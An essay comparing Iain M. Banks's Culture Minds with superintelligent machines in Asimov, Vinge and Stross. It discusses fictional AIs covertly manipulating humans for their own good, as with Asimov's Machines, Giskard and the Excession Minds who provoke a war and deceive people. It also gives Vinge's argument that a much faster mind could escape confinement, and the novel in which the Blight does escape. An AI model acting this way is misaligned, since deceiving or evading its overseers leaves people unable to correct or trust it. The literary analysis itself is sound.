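# Iain M. Banks's Culture Minds compared with the superintelligent machines of Asimov, Vinge, Stross and Reynolds

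## The Culture, its Minds and the books they are compared with

The Culture is a fictional society of humanlike people and intelligent machines, spread thinly through our galaxy, without money, formal laws or material scarcity. The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) invented it for a series of ten books, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Its most powerful citizens are artificial intelligences called Minds, which fly the starships and run the artificial worlds. Minds are superintelligent, meaning that they far exceed the best human minds in almost every respect, and they generally treat people well. This makes them useful to compare with the robots of Isaac Asimov and the stranger machines of Vernor Vinge, Alastair Reynolds and Charles Stross.

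Banks published general fiction as Iain Banks, starting with *The Wasp Factory* (1984), and science fiction as Iain M. Banks. The Culture books are space opera, large-scale adventure fiction set among the stars. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M* entry, *Consider Phlebas* was followed by *The Player of Games* (1988), the novella *The State of the Art* (1989, expanded into a collection in 1991), *Use of Weapons* (1990), *Excession* (1996), *Inversions* (1998) and *Look to Windward* (2000). After an eight-year gap came *Matter* (2008), *Surface Detail* (2010) and the last, *The Hydrogen Sonata*. *Inversions* usually appears without the "Culture novel" label, but Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, counts it as one because readers widely take two of its characters for Culture agents working incognito.

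Hardly any of these books are about ordinary life in the Culture. Banks said in an interview (Conyers 2011, *In conversation with David Conyers*) that trillions of people having a good time would be boring to read about, so he set his stories at the edges, where the Culture meets other civilisations. The characters tend to work for Contact, the part of the Culture that handles those meetings, or for its covert branch, Special Circumstances. The best single source on how the Culture runs at home is Banks's detailed essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). Ken MacLeod, a science fiction writer and school friend of Banks, posted it to the online discussion network Usenet on 10 August 1994, with a note that Banks had asked him to. Six of the ten books came later, so the essay is an early plan and the novels sometimes complicate it.

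### Ships that broke away

In the essay's history, people from seven or eight humanoid species founded the Culture about nine thousand years ago. They lived in ships and space habitats and banded together to stay free of the states and companies they came from. Banks thought that living in space favoured them. On a planet, a government can surround a rebellious district and starve it out. A ship or habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient to survive, so a distant ruler has little to withhold from it. The ruler can still blow it up, but then loses whatever it produced, and Banks reckoned that killing a hundred rebels tends to create two or three hundred more. He granted that the rulers might win many of these conflicts, but the rebels need to win only one.

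Inside each habitat, by contrast, everyone depends on everyone else and on the machinery that maintains the air, so Banks expected people there to share. He summarized this arrangement as "socialism within, anarchy without". The same dependence could support a gloomier conclusion, since whoever controls the air controls everyone who breathes it, and in the Culture a machine usually controls the air. Banks called the breakaway the point at which things could most easily have turned out differently.

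Banks's argument leads to independent habitats but not to a society where nobody needs to work, so he added a second force, artificial intelligence. By the time of the stories, the factories run themselves and human labour has become a kind of hobby. The Culture's people, about thirty trillion of them, usually live for three and a half to four centuries, can switch off pain, and can change sex over about a year.

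### What a Mind is

The Culture's machines differ widely in what they can think and feel, and the differences matter morally. Machines that feel nothing do most of the work. Banks held that any job can go to a machine well below the level of consciousness. Even a factory computer that would astonish us counts in the Culture as a glorified calculator, and he thought it no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. He repeated the point in a 2010 email interview, which Roberts (2014) published, saying that the machines that do the dirty work cannot suffer or get bored. Without that claim the Culture would look much like a slave society, but Banks asserts it more than he argues for it.

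Drones are individuals of roughly human intelligence, often a little above it, with the same rights as a human citizen. Banks told Conyers to picture floating, sarcastic suitcases.

Banks compares a starship's Mind to the brain in a human body. The Mind is the important part, and the rest of the ship is life support and transport. In the interview with Roberts, he explained that someone who regrows a lost limb is still the same person, but someone who regrew a brain without the information in the old one would be a different person. The same applies to a Mind and its ship. Ships don't need human crews, though most large ones carry plenty of people.

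The fugitive Mind in *Consider Phlebas* is about the size of a bus and weighs some 15,000 tons. Most of its thinking happens in hyperspace, a region outside ordinary space where, in Banks's invented physics, light travels faster, so a machine can think faster. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, collects passages from *Excession* on how fast its machines think. A drone in that novel needs 1,853 milliseconds to check all its own systems, scan its surroundings, review its position and deliver a monologue. To a drone, a month is like a series of life sentences. Minds are faster still, because drones of this sort think at the ordinary speed of light, which the narration calls shamefully slow. In their spare time the Minds invent universes with different physical laws and play in them.

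A Mind's abilities depend a good deal on what it controls. The largest regular ships, the General Systems Vehicles, are kilometres long and house millions of people and machines. Each holds everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can do, so a single surviving ship would preserve the whole civilisation in miniature. Banks wrote that one such ship had at least the abilities of a large state, and arguably those of a whole planet.

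Most people live on Orbitals, which are bigger still. An Orbital is a ring about three million kilometres across, with land and sea on its inner surface. It circles a star and spins roughly once a day, which supplies both gravity and the cycle of day and night. Banks liked how efficiently an Orbital uses matter. The matter in one Earth would make 1,500 of them, each with twenty times the Earth's surface area. The Hub floats at the centre of the ring, usually unattached, and houses the controlling AI, which is often a Mind. The Hub runs or helps to run the transport, factories and maintenance, routes everyone's messages, answers their questions and directs the ships coming and going.

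*Look to Windward* suggests how much people can come to depend on a Mind for their survival. The novel is set on Masaq', an Orbital with about 50 billion inhabitants, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Look to Windward*. An enemy agent has orders to destroy the Hub's Mind. The blog review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) says about ten per cent of the inhabitants would die in the ensuing chaos, which comes to five billion people. The rest would survive, so the Orbital evidently has other systems to fall back on.

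### Votes, manners and the slap-drone

On paper the Culture is about as democratic as a society can be. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen has one vote. When an issue concerns only part of a habitat, only the humans and machines who can reasonably claim that the result will affect them may vote. Debate takes place on the public information network, where Banks thought a single person could have the most influence. Afterwards a Hub or some other supervising machine usually carries out the decision and monitors it. Humans take turns as liaison officers, who have little executive power. One of the few rules the Culture applies strictly is that people should have access to power in inverse proportion to how much they want it.

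Voting applies more loosely on ships, because each ship has one brain, which limits what its passengers can sensibly vote on. In Banks's account, even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests ask for more parkland or a detour to see a supernova.

The Culture takes its votes seriously and uses them to settle the largest question it ever faces. Before the Idiran War, the galactic conflict in *Consider Phlebas*, ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight. The Culture let the minority that opposed the war declare itself neutral and leave with millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, and many of these people never rejoined.

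The weak spot is enforcement, since Banks describes no body that could make a Hub carry out a vote it disliked. Voters also rely on the Hub to communicate and to inform themselves. The arrangement holds because the Hubs respect it, so it depends almost entirely on the character of the machines. Perhaps this is why critics can't agree on a label. *Artificial intelligences and political organization* (Rumpala, 2012) describes a civilisation on anarchistic principles whose machines largely manage the community's affairs. *cultural critique commencing* (Raven, November 2026), a blog post announcing a rereading of all Banks's science fiction, instead follows the essayist Alan Jacobs in calling the Culture a liberal utopia. Both descriptions fit parts of the Culture, which has no identifiable government but does have a very capable administration.

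The Culture has no laws either, at least none that we would recognise, and relies mostly on manners. Others won't speak to people who behave badly or invite them to parties, and may publish sarcastic anonymous articles about them on the network. Theft has little point because anyone can have anything. Would-be tyrants are mostly diverted into elaborate games, many in virtual reality. If one takes a private starship to play God on some backward planet, Contact is free to follow and intervene.

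Murder is the worst crime in the Culture, and Banks defines it to include both the irretrievable death of a human brain and the total loss of an AI's personality. The Culture offers a murderer treatment and assigns them a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never kill again. Milder versions exist for people who are violent but have not killed. Banks also wrote that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, which is hard to reconcile with the slap-drone, since a murderer can refuse the treatment but apparently not the drone. The sentence is humane by most standards, with no prison or pain, but it depends on machines good enough to provide an incorruptible guard for every murderer, for centuries if necessary.

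### Why Banks built it this way

Banks invented the Culture to solve a plot problem. In the 1970s he was planning *Use of Weapons*, whose hero, Zakalwe, is a supremely capable soldier. Banks wanted him to fight for the good side, but good societies don't tend to produce such people. So, as he explained to Roberts, he invented an employer that was basically decent but willing to hire a Zakalwe for its dirty work, and that could prove with statistics that the work was justified. He meant to use the idea once, but then began to connect his other ideas to it.

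Banks was also reacting against the science fiction he was reading. He found British science fiction of the time "a bit miserablist" and American science fiction "too right wing", and he wanted to combine the thoughtfulness of the first with the energy and optimism of the second. His reaction is open in *Consider Phlebas*, whose dynamic hero, Horza, fights against the Culture. Horza is in the wrong and dies, though readers used to American adventure stories will assume he is in the right. On the Estate of Iain Banks' *Consider Phlebas* page, Banks describes the book as partly a rude gesture at the habits of such stories. The SF Encyclopedia notes that the doomed civilisation Horza serves closely resembles the standard galactic empire of routine space opera.

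Banks's machines came from a firm belief about the real future. He considered faster-than-light travel make-believe, but thought artificial intelligence "probably inevitable" provided that humanity didn't destroy itself first. In the 1994 essay he answered three objections. The first was that living things have some special ingredient no machine could copy, which he thought possible but unlikely. The second was that awareness lives in a supernatural soul, which he thought equally improbable, adding that he wrote as an atheist. The third was that matter cannot become self-aware, and he left readers to spot the problem, which is that they are self-aware and made of matter.

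These answers support the claim that thinking machines are possible, but not that they are inevitable. For the stronger claim, Banks relied mostly on his sense of how technology develops. He told Roberts that the debates about AI reminded him of the experts who once decided that no rocket could lift its own weight into orbit, because they hadn't thought of building rockets in stages. That story shows only that experts can be wrong.

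For his fiction, Banks relied on a narrower claim. He expected strong and steadily improving AI to exist well before anyone could travel between the stars. If so, the usual starship bridge, where a human captain gives orders to the ship's AI, makes no sense. He told Conyers that this would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about, and that it had seemed clear to him back in the seventies. He therefore made the ships their own masters. That reasoning doesn't imply that they would be kind, and Banks allowed that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us.

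### The other machines

The works to set beside the Culture span 65 years:

- **Isaac Asimov, the robot stories (from 1940):** robots whose makers build ranked rules of conduct into them, the Three Laws of Robotics.
- **Vernor Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992):** a galaxy divided into Zones of Thought, regions whose physics limits how intelligent anything there can be.
- **Vernor Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993):** an essay on the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans.
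- **Alastair Reynolds, *Revelation Space* (2000):** ancient machines that wipe out civilisations which spread among the stars.
- **Charles Stross, *Singularity Sky* (2003):** a godlike AI that mostly leaves humanity alone but forbids any use of time travel that could threaten its own existence.
- **Charles Stross, *Accelerando* (2005):** several generations of one family living through the rise of machines that outgrow them.

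Of the works compared with Banks's, only Asimov's stories were available to him when he was devising the Culture in the 1970s. All these writers had to settle, intentionally or not, what makes the machines behave as they do and what the machines leave for people to do.

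## How Asimov's laws and the Minds' own desires govern conduct

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940 because he was tired of a stock plot in which someone invents a robot and the robot destroys its inventor. His own robots would be "machines designed by engineers", and he assumed that competent engineers would build in safeguards. He worked these out with John W. Campbell, a science fiction editor. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, examines them as if they were a real design. In order of priority, they are:

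- **First Law:** a robot may not injure a person, or stand by while a person comes to harm.
- **Second Law:** a robot must do what people tell it, unless that would break the First Law.
- **Third Law:** a robot must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other laws.

The makers of Asimov's robots build the laws into the circuits of every robot's brain, so the idea of breaking one should never occur to a robot. *I Ought to be Thy Adam* (Googe, 2017), a thesis on Asimov's early robot stories, describes the laws as a practical ethics of behaviour that is simple to explain and easy to enforce. The laws don't require a robot to like anyone. Banks instead wrote about machines that follow no laws and mostly do as they please.

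### The robot that ran in circles

Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), the first story to state the laws, is also about how they can go wrong. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that protects their station from the sun. They send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. When he doesn't come back, they find him circling the pool and talking nonsense.

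The laws work more like forces of varying strength than like commands. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. Speedy was expensive, so his makers gave him an unusually strong Third Law. Gases near the pool could corrode him, and the danger grows as he approaches. Far from the pool, the order outweighs the danger and he walks towards it. Close to the pool, the danger outweighs the order and he backs away. The two balance at a fixed distance, which forms a ring around the pool.

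The engineers first try to move Speedy by increasing the danger, but he only settles at a new point of balance. Powell then walks out into the lethal heat. This triggers the First Law, which overrides everything else, and Speedy rushes to rescue Powell.

All of Speedy's parts work. Someone strengthened one of his laws for commercial reasons, someone else gave him a careless order, and nobody had considered how the two would interact.

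In other stories, the trouble comes from the wording of the laws or of an order, and Clarke collects several examples. A robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins an experiment, because "firmly" means something different to a machine that strong. A robot that can read minds tells people what they want to hear, because hurting their feelings counts as harm. Even the first robot, Robbie, has to use judgment when he knocks the breath out of a small girl to save her from a tractor. Robbie's decision is easy, but such judgments are much harder for a robot that runs the world.

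### From one person to all of humanity

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines, one for each region, manage the world economy. Small things start to go wrong, such as a steel company making too much steel and a canal falling behind schedule. The world's chief administrator, Stephen Byerley, suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement who hold important posts are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to ban the movement.

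Susan Calvin, Asimov's expert on robot psychology, tells Byerley not to bother. The Machines would have noticed any disobedience and allowed for it, so the errors must be deliberate. They are just large enough to strip the movement's members of their influence, and nobody suffers much. Calvin concludes that the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Humanity would be worse off without them, so their first duty is to protect themselves, which used to be a robot's last. The Machines don't explain any of this to people, because knowing would hurt them. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because it means an end to war.

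Asimov made the wider rule official in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where two robots, Daneel and Giskard, arrive at a Zeroth Law that ranks above the other three: a robot may not harm humanity, or let humanity come to harm through inaction. Giskard has to apply it when an enemy of Earth plans to make the planet's crust slowly radioactive. He can read and adjust minds and could prevent this, but he lets it happen over a century and a half because he believes that people driven off Earth will settle the galaxy and be better for it. His uncertainty about whether he is right destroys his brain.

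A robot can usually tell whether a falling rock will hurt someone, but to apply the Zeroth Law, Giskard needed a theory of history that could predict what would harm humanity. The law also lets a robot do almost anything if it is confident enough in its forecasts. The only check on Giskard in the story is his breakdown, which comes after he has made his decision, and Daneel survives to continue applying the law.

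The same novel contains an easier way round the laws. On the planet Solaria, robots accept only people with a Solarian accent as human, so they are free to attack anyone else. In a passage Clarke quotes, a character observes that even the First Law might be "whatever those who design robots define them to be".

### What a Mind is built to want

In his essay on how the Culture works, Banks gives its AIs a few built-in desires. For nearly all of the Culture's history, its AIs have been designed by other AIs. The designers allow a lot of variety, but they make sure that each new AI wants to live, to have experiences and to understand things, and that it finds its existence and thoughts rewarding.

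The list doesn't mention obeying people, or even liking them, so a Mind's kindness must come from something else, and part of that is curiosity. Banks thought that an intelligent machine would value the unknown and find a uniform universe unbearable. He considered machines that do nothing but copy themselves until they have used up all the matter they can reach, and decided that a real AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring. This gives a Mind a reason to keep the galaxy varied, but not quite a reason to be kind, since war and cruelty also add variety.

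Banks told Conyers that humans also, in a way, give the Minds a reason to live. Fetlińska emphasises emotion more, arguing that the machines look after people because they share enough feelings to sympathise with them. In the short story "Descendant", an intelligent spacesuit carries its dead owner for 34 days, although it could travel faster without the body. When someone asks why, it replies, "Call it sentiment." Sympathy doesn't have to include respect, though, and one drone in *Excession* can't stand humans, whom it considers slow and squidgy.

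Chapter six of *Look to Windward*, which Fetlińska quotes, says that anyone building a mind greater than their own would be unwise to make one that loathes them. It adds that AIs keep something of the character of the civilisation that made them. Some civilisations have tried to avoid this by building AIs with none of their makers' values or assumptions. They call these perfect AIs, and every one Sublimes almost at once, leaving the physical universe for another plane of existence. According to the blog review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks*, the Culture is nearly alone in taking this as a personal insult.

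The insult makes sense, because the Culture could Sublime and has decided not to. Banks told Roberts that Subliming is ultimately a selfish act, and that the Culture stays behind to make the physical universe a better place. In these books, a perfect AI, one without bias, evidently sees no reason to stay, so it leaves and is neither kind nor cruel to people. The Minds stay and help because of a bias they inherited from the people who first built AIs.

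### Machines that turn out badly

The Culture leaves its AIs so much room to develop that some turn out badly. Banks wrote that a small number have serious personality problems. The Culture offers these AIs a choice of redesign with their cooperation, a more limited role than they might otherwise have had, or a similarly restricted exile.

In *The Player of Games*, the drone Mawhrin-Skel was made for Special Circumstances, the Culture's covert branch, which rejected it because of its unstable personality. It resents this and blackmails a famous game-player, Gurgeh, to get its job back. On the last page, the narrator turns out to be a drone that posed as Mawhrin-Skel to manoeuvre Gurgeh into a mission. The drone that seemed to be the best example of a faulty AI in the series may therefore have been working properly and doing its job.

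Minds mostly restrain one another through manners, as the Culture's humans do. Short of violence, the worst thing a Mind can do is read someone's thoughts without permission. In *Excession*, a ship called the *Grey Area* does this to investigate crimes such as genocide. Other ships despise it, avoid it and call it *Meatfucker*. But they don't stop it, and they are willing to use it when they need a ship to carry a passenger in a crisis.

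The safety of Asimov's robots depends on their makers getting three rules right, because every robot shares the rules and would share any mistake in them. Banks, by contrast, assumed that individual Minds would go wrong and relied on the others to notice. That works as long as most Minds are sound and the unsound ones don't act together.

### A war for a good cause

In *Excession*, some Minds act together. A black sphere appears in space and resists every attempt to examine it. An informal group of Minds, the Interesting Times Gang, takes charge of the Culture's response. The Affront, a species that enjoys cruelty, also wants the sphere and captures a store of Culture warships to help get it.

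Some of the Minds handling the crisis tempted the Affront into attacking because they wanted an excuse for war. They thought they had a moral duty to end the Affront's cruelty, and apparently didn't expect the rest of the Culture to agree to a war unless the Affront attacked first. The long war they had in mind doesn't happen, largely because another ship, the *Sleeper Service*, reveals an enormous fleet it has been building in secret.

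The *Sleeper Service* runs a smaller scheme of its own. In return for its help, it demands that Special Circumstances deliver a man called Genar-Hofoen, whose former lover Dajeil has lived aboard in near-solitude for forty years. The ship blames itself for how their relationship ended and wants them to make up. Special Circumstances gives Genar-Hofoen a false reason for the trip.

This closely resembles "The Evitable Conflict". In both stories, machines decide what is good for others, arrange events to bring it about, and keep their plans secret because they expect objections. People cannot find out about the plans, let alone vote on them. The Culture held a vote before its earlier war with the Idirans, but a vote is worth much less if a few Minds can stage the provocation for a war.

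The conspirators in *Excession* risk a great many lives, whereas Asimov's Machines only cause a few people to lose their jobs. Humans know equally little about what is happening in both stories, but in *Excession* other Minds might catch the conspirators. Asimov's Machines all follow the same law and reach the same conclusions, so none of them would object to what the others are doing. Minds disagree with one another, so the conspirators have to hide from their fellow Minds, some of whom become suspicious and investigate.

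The First Law also leaves a machine less choice than a Mind's own desires do. It forbids a robot to let harm happen through inaction, so a robot that foresees harm has to step in, and the further ahead it can see, the more it has to interfere. If it can forecast well enough and applies Asimov's rules to humanity as a whole, it has to practise covert paternalism. A Mind may do the same, but it can also choose not to interfere, as most Minds had done with the Affront in *Excession*.

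*The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, takes a more favorable view of the Minds. It says that they monitor everyone to keep them contented but seem to stop listening when asked, and that no Mind ever harms a person. This is a fair description of life at home on an Orbital, but it is hard to extend to Minds who start a war.

The sphere has also been watching. It is a visitor from beyond this universe, far superior to the Minds, and it leaves after judging that this universe's inhabitants aren't ready to meet its makers. These Minds did not follow the mathematician I. J. Good's proposal that we treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us.

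### What the laws cost

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought Asimov's laws could not control a machine much cleverer than its makers. He argued that any rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than a machine without them. Since people compete in business, in war and even in art, someone would build the more dangerous version.

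In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a company weakens the First Law because it is delaying work that has a deadline, though nobody wants an unsafe robot. The researchers work in radiation that is harmless to people for short periods but ruins robots, and the robots keep stopping the work by rushing in to save them. The company therefore secretly supplies a few robots that may not injure people but don't have to protect them. When an irritated researcher tells one of these to get lost, it takes him literally and hides among 62 robots that look exactly like it. Susan Calvin has to find it before it becomes dangerous.

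Vinge's argument is strongest when many rivals can build such machines. In Asimov's early stories, one company dominates the industry, and the laws are so basic to its robots' brains that leaving them out would mean redesigning the brains from scratch. Even that company weakens the First Law when a customer's need is great enough. How quickly builders would weaken or abandon the laws therefore depends on how much the laws reduce performance, which Vinge didn't try to estimate.

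The argument has less force against Banks. Having to obey a rule may reduce a machine's abilities, but a Mind looks after people because it likes them, and it would gain only slightly more time for other things if it stopped. Vinge himself called Asimov's idea a wonderful dream, and imagined a "willing slave" so capable that it could grant all our safe wishes and still have 99.9% of its time free. The Mind that runs an Orbital has similar time to spare, but it serves people by choice.

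Vinge's word "slave" points to the moral objection to the laws. Clarke says that the Second Law makes robots slaves to humans and seems to require a robot to take itself apart if someone tells it to. Asimov's robots rarely complain, but the laws hardly allow them to.

Charles Stross's *Saturn's Children* (2008) criticizes Asimov's laws from the robots' side. Humanity has died out and left behind the intelligent robots that it conditioned to obey. The narrator, Freya, was designed as a sexual companion for humans and has never met one. Rich robots own the others and control them with devices that force them to obey. Some factions want to recreate a living human, because robots would find it almost impossible to refuse him anything, and whoever controlled him would control them. Asimov's laws rest on the assumption that there will be people who deserve protection, but in Stross's novel the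 robots' conditioning has outlasted humanity, and anyone can exploit it.

Minds and drones can refuse. Some ships, known as Eccentrics, drop out of ordinary Culture life, and a drone in *The Hydrogen Sonata* has spent centuries in a desert making sand sculptures. Someone else chose what these machines want, which is open to objection, but the same is true of us, and the Culture's designers at least choose wants that are good for the machine. A designer who gave a machine a longing to serve would be much closer to making a slave.

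### Where the kindness comes from

Boris the Brave's *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), a blog post that deliberately reads the books against their obvious meaning, disputes their occasional suggestion that the Minds are good because they are too intelligent to be anything else. The novels also contain superintelligences that don't share the Minds' values, so the post argues that intelligence can't be the explanation. It concludes that the founding Minds must have locked in their own values, and that the established Minds stay in charge by being stronger than any newcomer and by keeping watch.

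*Look to Windward* shows that great power and a higher plane of existence need not improve anyone's morals, though its example involves beings who began as people, not machines. The Chelgrians, a species with a strict caste system, have a heaven run by those of their people who have Sublimed. These godlike beings refuse to admit the dead of a recent civil war until someone kills an equal number of Culture citizens in revenge.

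Boris the Brave is right that intelligence isn't enough to make an AI kind, and Banks left himself open to this objection. His remarks about what a real AI would find boring assume that intelligence brings good taste, and he told Roberts that he hoped for AIs "smarter and more decent than we are", as if greater intelligence and decency might come together. He gave a better explanation in the essay, where he suggested that careful design of a real AI's software might make it more willing to deal with humans. *Look to Windward* says that AIs take after their makers. On this account, the Minds are kind because kind people made the first AIs, and their intelligence only makes them good at being kind. The novel's perfect AIs support this, since they are highly intelligent but have no interest in helping.

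This explanation also has a gap. The advice in *Look to Windward* is to avoid building something that hates you, which protects humans when humans build the AI. But the Culture's AIs have been designed by other AIs for thousands of years, and a Mind that follows the advice will make sure that its successor likes Minds. Humans stay safe only if every generation of machines also passes on a fondness for humans, even though doing so doesn't protect the machines themselves. Banks doesn't say how the Minds manage this. It probably helps that there are so many of them, since the others would notice a new Mind that didn't care about people. Boris the Brave accuses the Culture of having locked-in values, but if he is right, those fixed values help keep its humans safe.

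One Mind in the novels loses a desire that its designers gave it, the desire to live. The Mind that runs the Orbital in *Look to Windward* fought in the Idiran War, lost its twin there and has never got over what it did. It discovers a plot to destroy it and quietly prevents the attack. Quilan, the Chelgrian sent to carry out the attack, also wants to die. The Mind arranges for a successor to take over the Orbital, so that none of its people will come to harm, and then it and Quilan end their lives together.

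## What superhuman machines leave for people to do

Vernor Vinge expected superhuman machines to change the world so much that he found it hard to write stories set after their arrival. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he had first called that arrival a singularity in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. In his 1993 essay, he argued that animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. He thought machines that could run these trials faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals. They would also design their own successors, so he expected the change to be sudden.

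Vinge thought that science fiction writers had felt the effects first, especially those who try to work out realistically what technology could do. They used to set their wonders millions of years ahead. Now their most careful guesses soon ran into "an opaque wall across the future", because a writer can't work out the plans of someone far cleverer. Even an empire confined to our solar system might lie behind the wall. Vinge told Blaschke that this was sad, since neither he nor his readers were posthuman.

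For about thirty years, enthusiasts had predicted that thinking machines would arrive within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated the later date to John Ottinger in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011), with an exception for catastrophes such as nuclear war. As of December 2026, about four years of that window remain. AI can prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations, but people still do many things better.

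### Fast minds and strange minds

One of Vinge's two kinds of superhuman mind, the weakly superhuman, thinks as we do, only faster. He argued that nobody could keep such a machine safely locked up, and asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. If a jailer took one minute to answer a question, the prisoner would wait nearly two years. Two weeks of the jailers' time would give the prisoner more than 38,000 years to plan an escape.

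A strongly superhuman mind differs from a human mind in kind, not just in speed. Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. He could say little about what strong superhumanity would be like, except that such minds could probably copy and merge parts of themselves and share thoughts much faster than speech allows. The idea of a separate self might then stop making sense.

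In Banks's books, the drone that delivers a monologue in under two seconds is weakly superhuman, while the Minds, who invent universes for fun, seem to be something more. But Banks kept the Minds on our side of Vinge's wall by giving them recognisable personalities. They joke, sulk and feel guilty in ways any reader can follow.

Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs before people lost control, leaving productive work to a shrinking elite. After the Singularity, humanity might die out, but he could imagine worse. The new world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, and some of these might be very humanlike except for a devotion to one task so extreme that we would treat it as an illness. They might be the closest thing to humans left.

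At best, people would become superhuman themselves, perhaps by linking their brains closely to computers. Vinge thought this might be easier than building an AI from scratch, though he worried that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Those who preferred to stay as they were could hope for kind treatment, and perhaps for "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Life in the Culture is close to this, although the Minds aren't slaves.

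Vinge doubted that anyone could live forever without changing. He thought that after a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would repeat itself like a tape loop, while one that kept growing would have less and less in common with the person it used to be. Most of Banks's humans avoid the problem by dying after a few centuries.

### A galaxy that limits thought

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge got round the wall by changing the laws of physics. The galaxy has four nested regions, the Zones of Thought, and the limit on intelligence rises with distance from the centre. In the Unthinking Depths, around the core, even human-level thought is impossible, so a crew that strayed in would become too stupid to fly out. The next region out is the Slow Zone, which includes Earth. People can think there, but computers never become truly intelligent and nothing travels faster than light.

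Farther out, in the Beyond, both become possible, and many civilisations trade and argue over a shared network. The outermost region, the Transcend, is home to the Powers, godlike minds whose concerns make little sense to anyone below. A civilisation that goes through its own Singularity becomes a Power and moves there.

Nobody in the novel knows whether the Zones are natural. In *A Finite Future* (2011), the novelist Jo Walton takes them to be the work of superhuman minds. She thinks the Singularity is "completely kooky", but she compares Vinge's belief in it to a strict verse form, a restriction that made him more inventive. Vinge told Blaschke that the Zones were "a very tunable restriction on progress", and told Raymond McCauley in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009) that they were just a fiction to make the stories possible.

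The plot begins when human researchers find an archive billions of years old, just inside the Transcend. *LLMs through the eyes of Vinge* (2026), a forum post, stresses the researchers' confidence that they could isolate anything they woke and turn it off if it was dangerous. They wake the Blight, a hostile Power that spreads over the communication network, takes over the rulers of each world and sacrifices whole civilisations to gain more power. Vinge's essay, published a year after the novel, dismissed confining such a mind as impractical.

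A few people escape with a device, the Countermeasure, that can stop the Blight. Another Power rebuilt Pham Nuwen, the man who finally uses it, from old remains to act as its agent. The Countermeasure pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years, so the Blight can no longer think and dies. It also ruins thousands of civilisations that depended on the technology of the Beyond and kills trillions.

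People matter in this story because they can still function in places where Powers can't. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, humans are a very minor player in the novel's galaxy, but Vinge gives them room to act. In his *Introduction* to a new edition, the critic John Clute (2020) judged that, of a group that included Banks, Reynolds and Stross, only Vinge had designed a galaxy truly fit for telling stories in. The design is hard on the people who live there, because they can only be safe from a hostile Power by giving up the machines they rely on.

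*The Children of the Sky* (2011) follows some of the survivors, now stuck in the Slow Zone. The young ones grew up with near-superhuman "thinking tools" and can do little without them. They think writing programs by hand is for small children and idiots, and can't understand why the ship's computer won't produce a cure for a disease. They eventually rebel, largely because they want their machines back. Banks's humans depend on the Minds at least as much, but he never strands a whole community without a Mind.

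### People in place of machines

Vinge set *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) about thirty thousand years earlier, entirely inside the Slow Zone. He told Salon (*Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, 1999) that it showed a universe in which the technological optimists are wrong and computers never get past a certain level. The characters don't know that the Zones exist. They have spread to many stars in slower-than-light ships, and they use the name "Failed Dreams" for AI and the other things they never managed to build.

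Since machines can't do skilled thinking, one society, the Emergents, uses people instead. It infects them with a virus that technicians can control, and the victims become Focused, caring about nothing except their speciality. The Focused work as slaves, translating, writing programs, flying ships and designing parks, and no longer want any other life. *Two Vernor Vinge book reviews*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the novel presents AI as too rigid and uncreative for this work, which is harder to believe now. The Focused also resemble the humanlike minds in Vinge's essay that are obsessed with a single task, except that the Emergents make them from people.

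In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011), Walton recalls many readers saying online that they would use Focus if it were voluntary and reversible. She doubts that it would stay voluntary, because employers would soon hire only people who agreed to it. Vinge's character Pham Nuwen is tempted by Focus because it might let him found the empire he has always wanted, one that would stop civilisations from collapsing. He gives up the plan when he understands what Focus does to its victims.

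The Culture also needs a great deal of work done, but Banks gives it to machines that feel nothing. The Emergents, in Vinge's Slow Zone, have no such machines, so people have to do their skilled labour. Compared with that, the Culture's unfeeling factories look like one of its most important inventions.

Vinge thought life without superhuman minds would be precarious even for decent societies. He told the newsletter Prometheus (1999) that if technology levelled off, utopias might be hard to sustain. In the novel, a rich and well-educated society nearly collapses because it has made everything so efficient that it has no slack when something breaks.

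### Gods and corporations in Stross

Vinge's essay greatly influenced science fiction writers, according to Locus magazine, and many used it as a starting point. Charles Stross wrote two very different novels about what happens to people after a Singularity.

In *Singularity Sky* (2003), an AI called the Eschaton appears on Earth in the twenty-first century and immediately scatters nine-tenths of humanity over thousands of light years, sending some of them far into the past. Each new world gets a monument with a message, reproduced on the website Fourmilab, that begins "I am the Eschaton. I am not your god." The Eschaton then forbids anyone to violate causality in its past, and the message ends "Or else." Someone with a time machine could prevent the Eschaton from ever existing, and it is willing to blow up stars to stop them.

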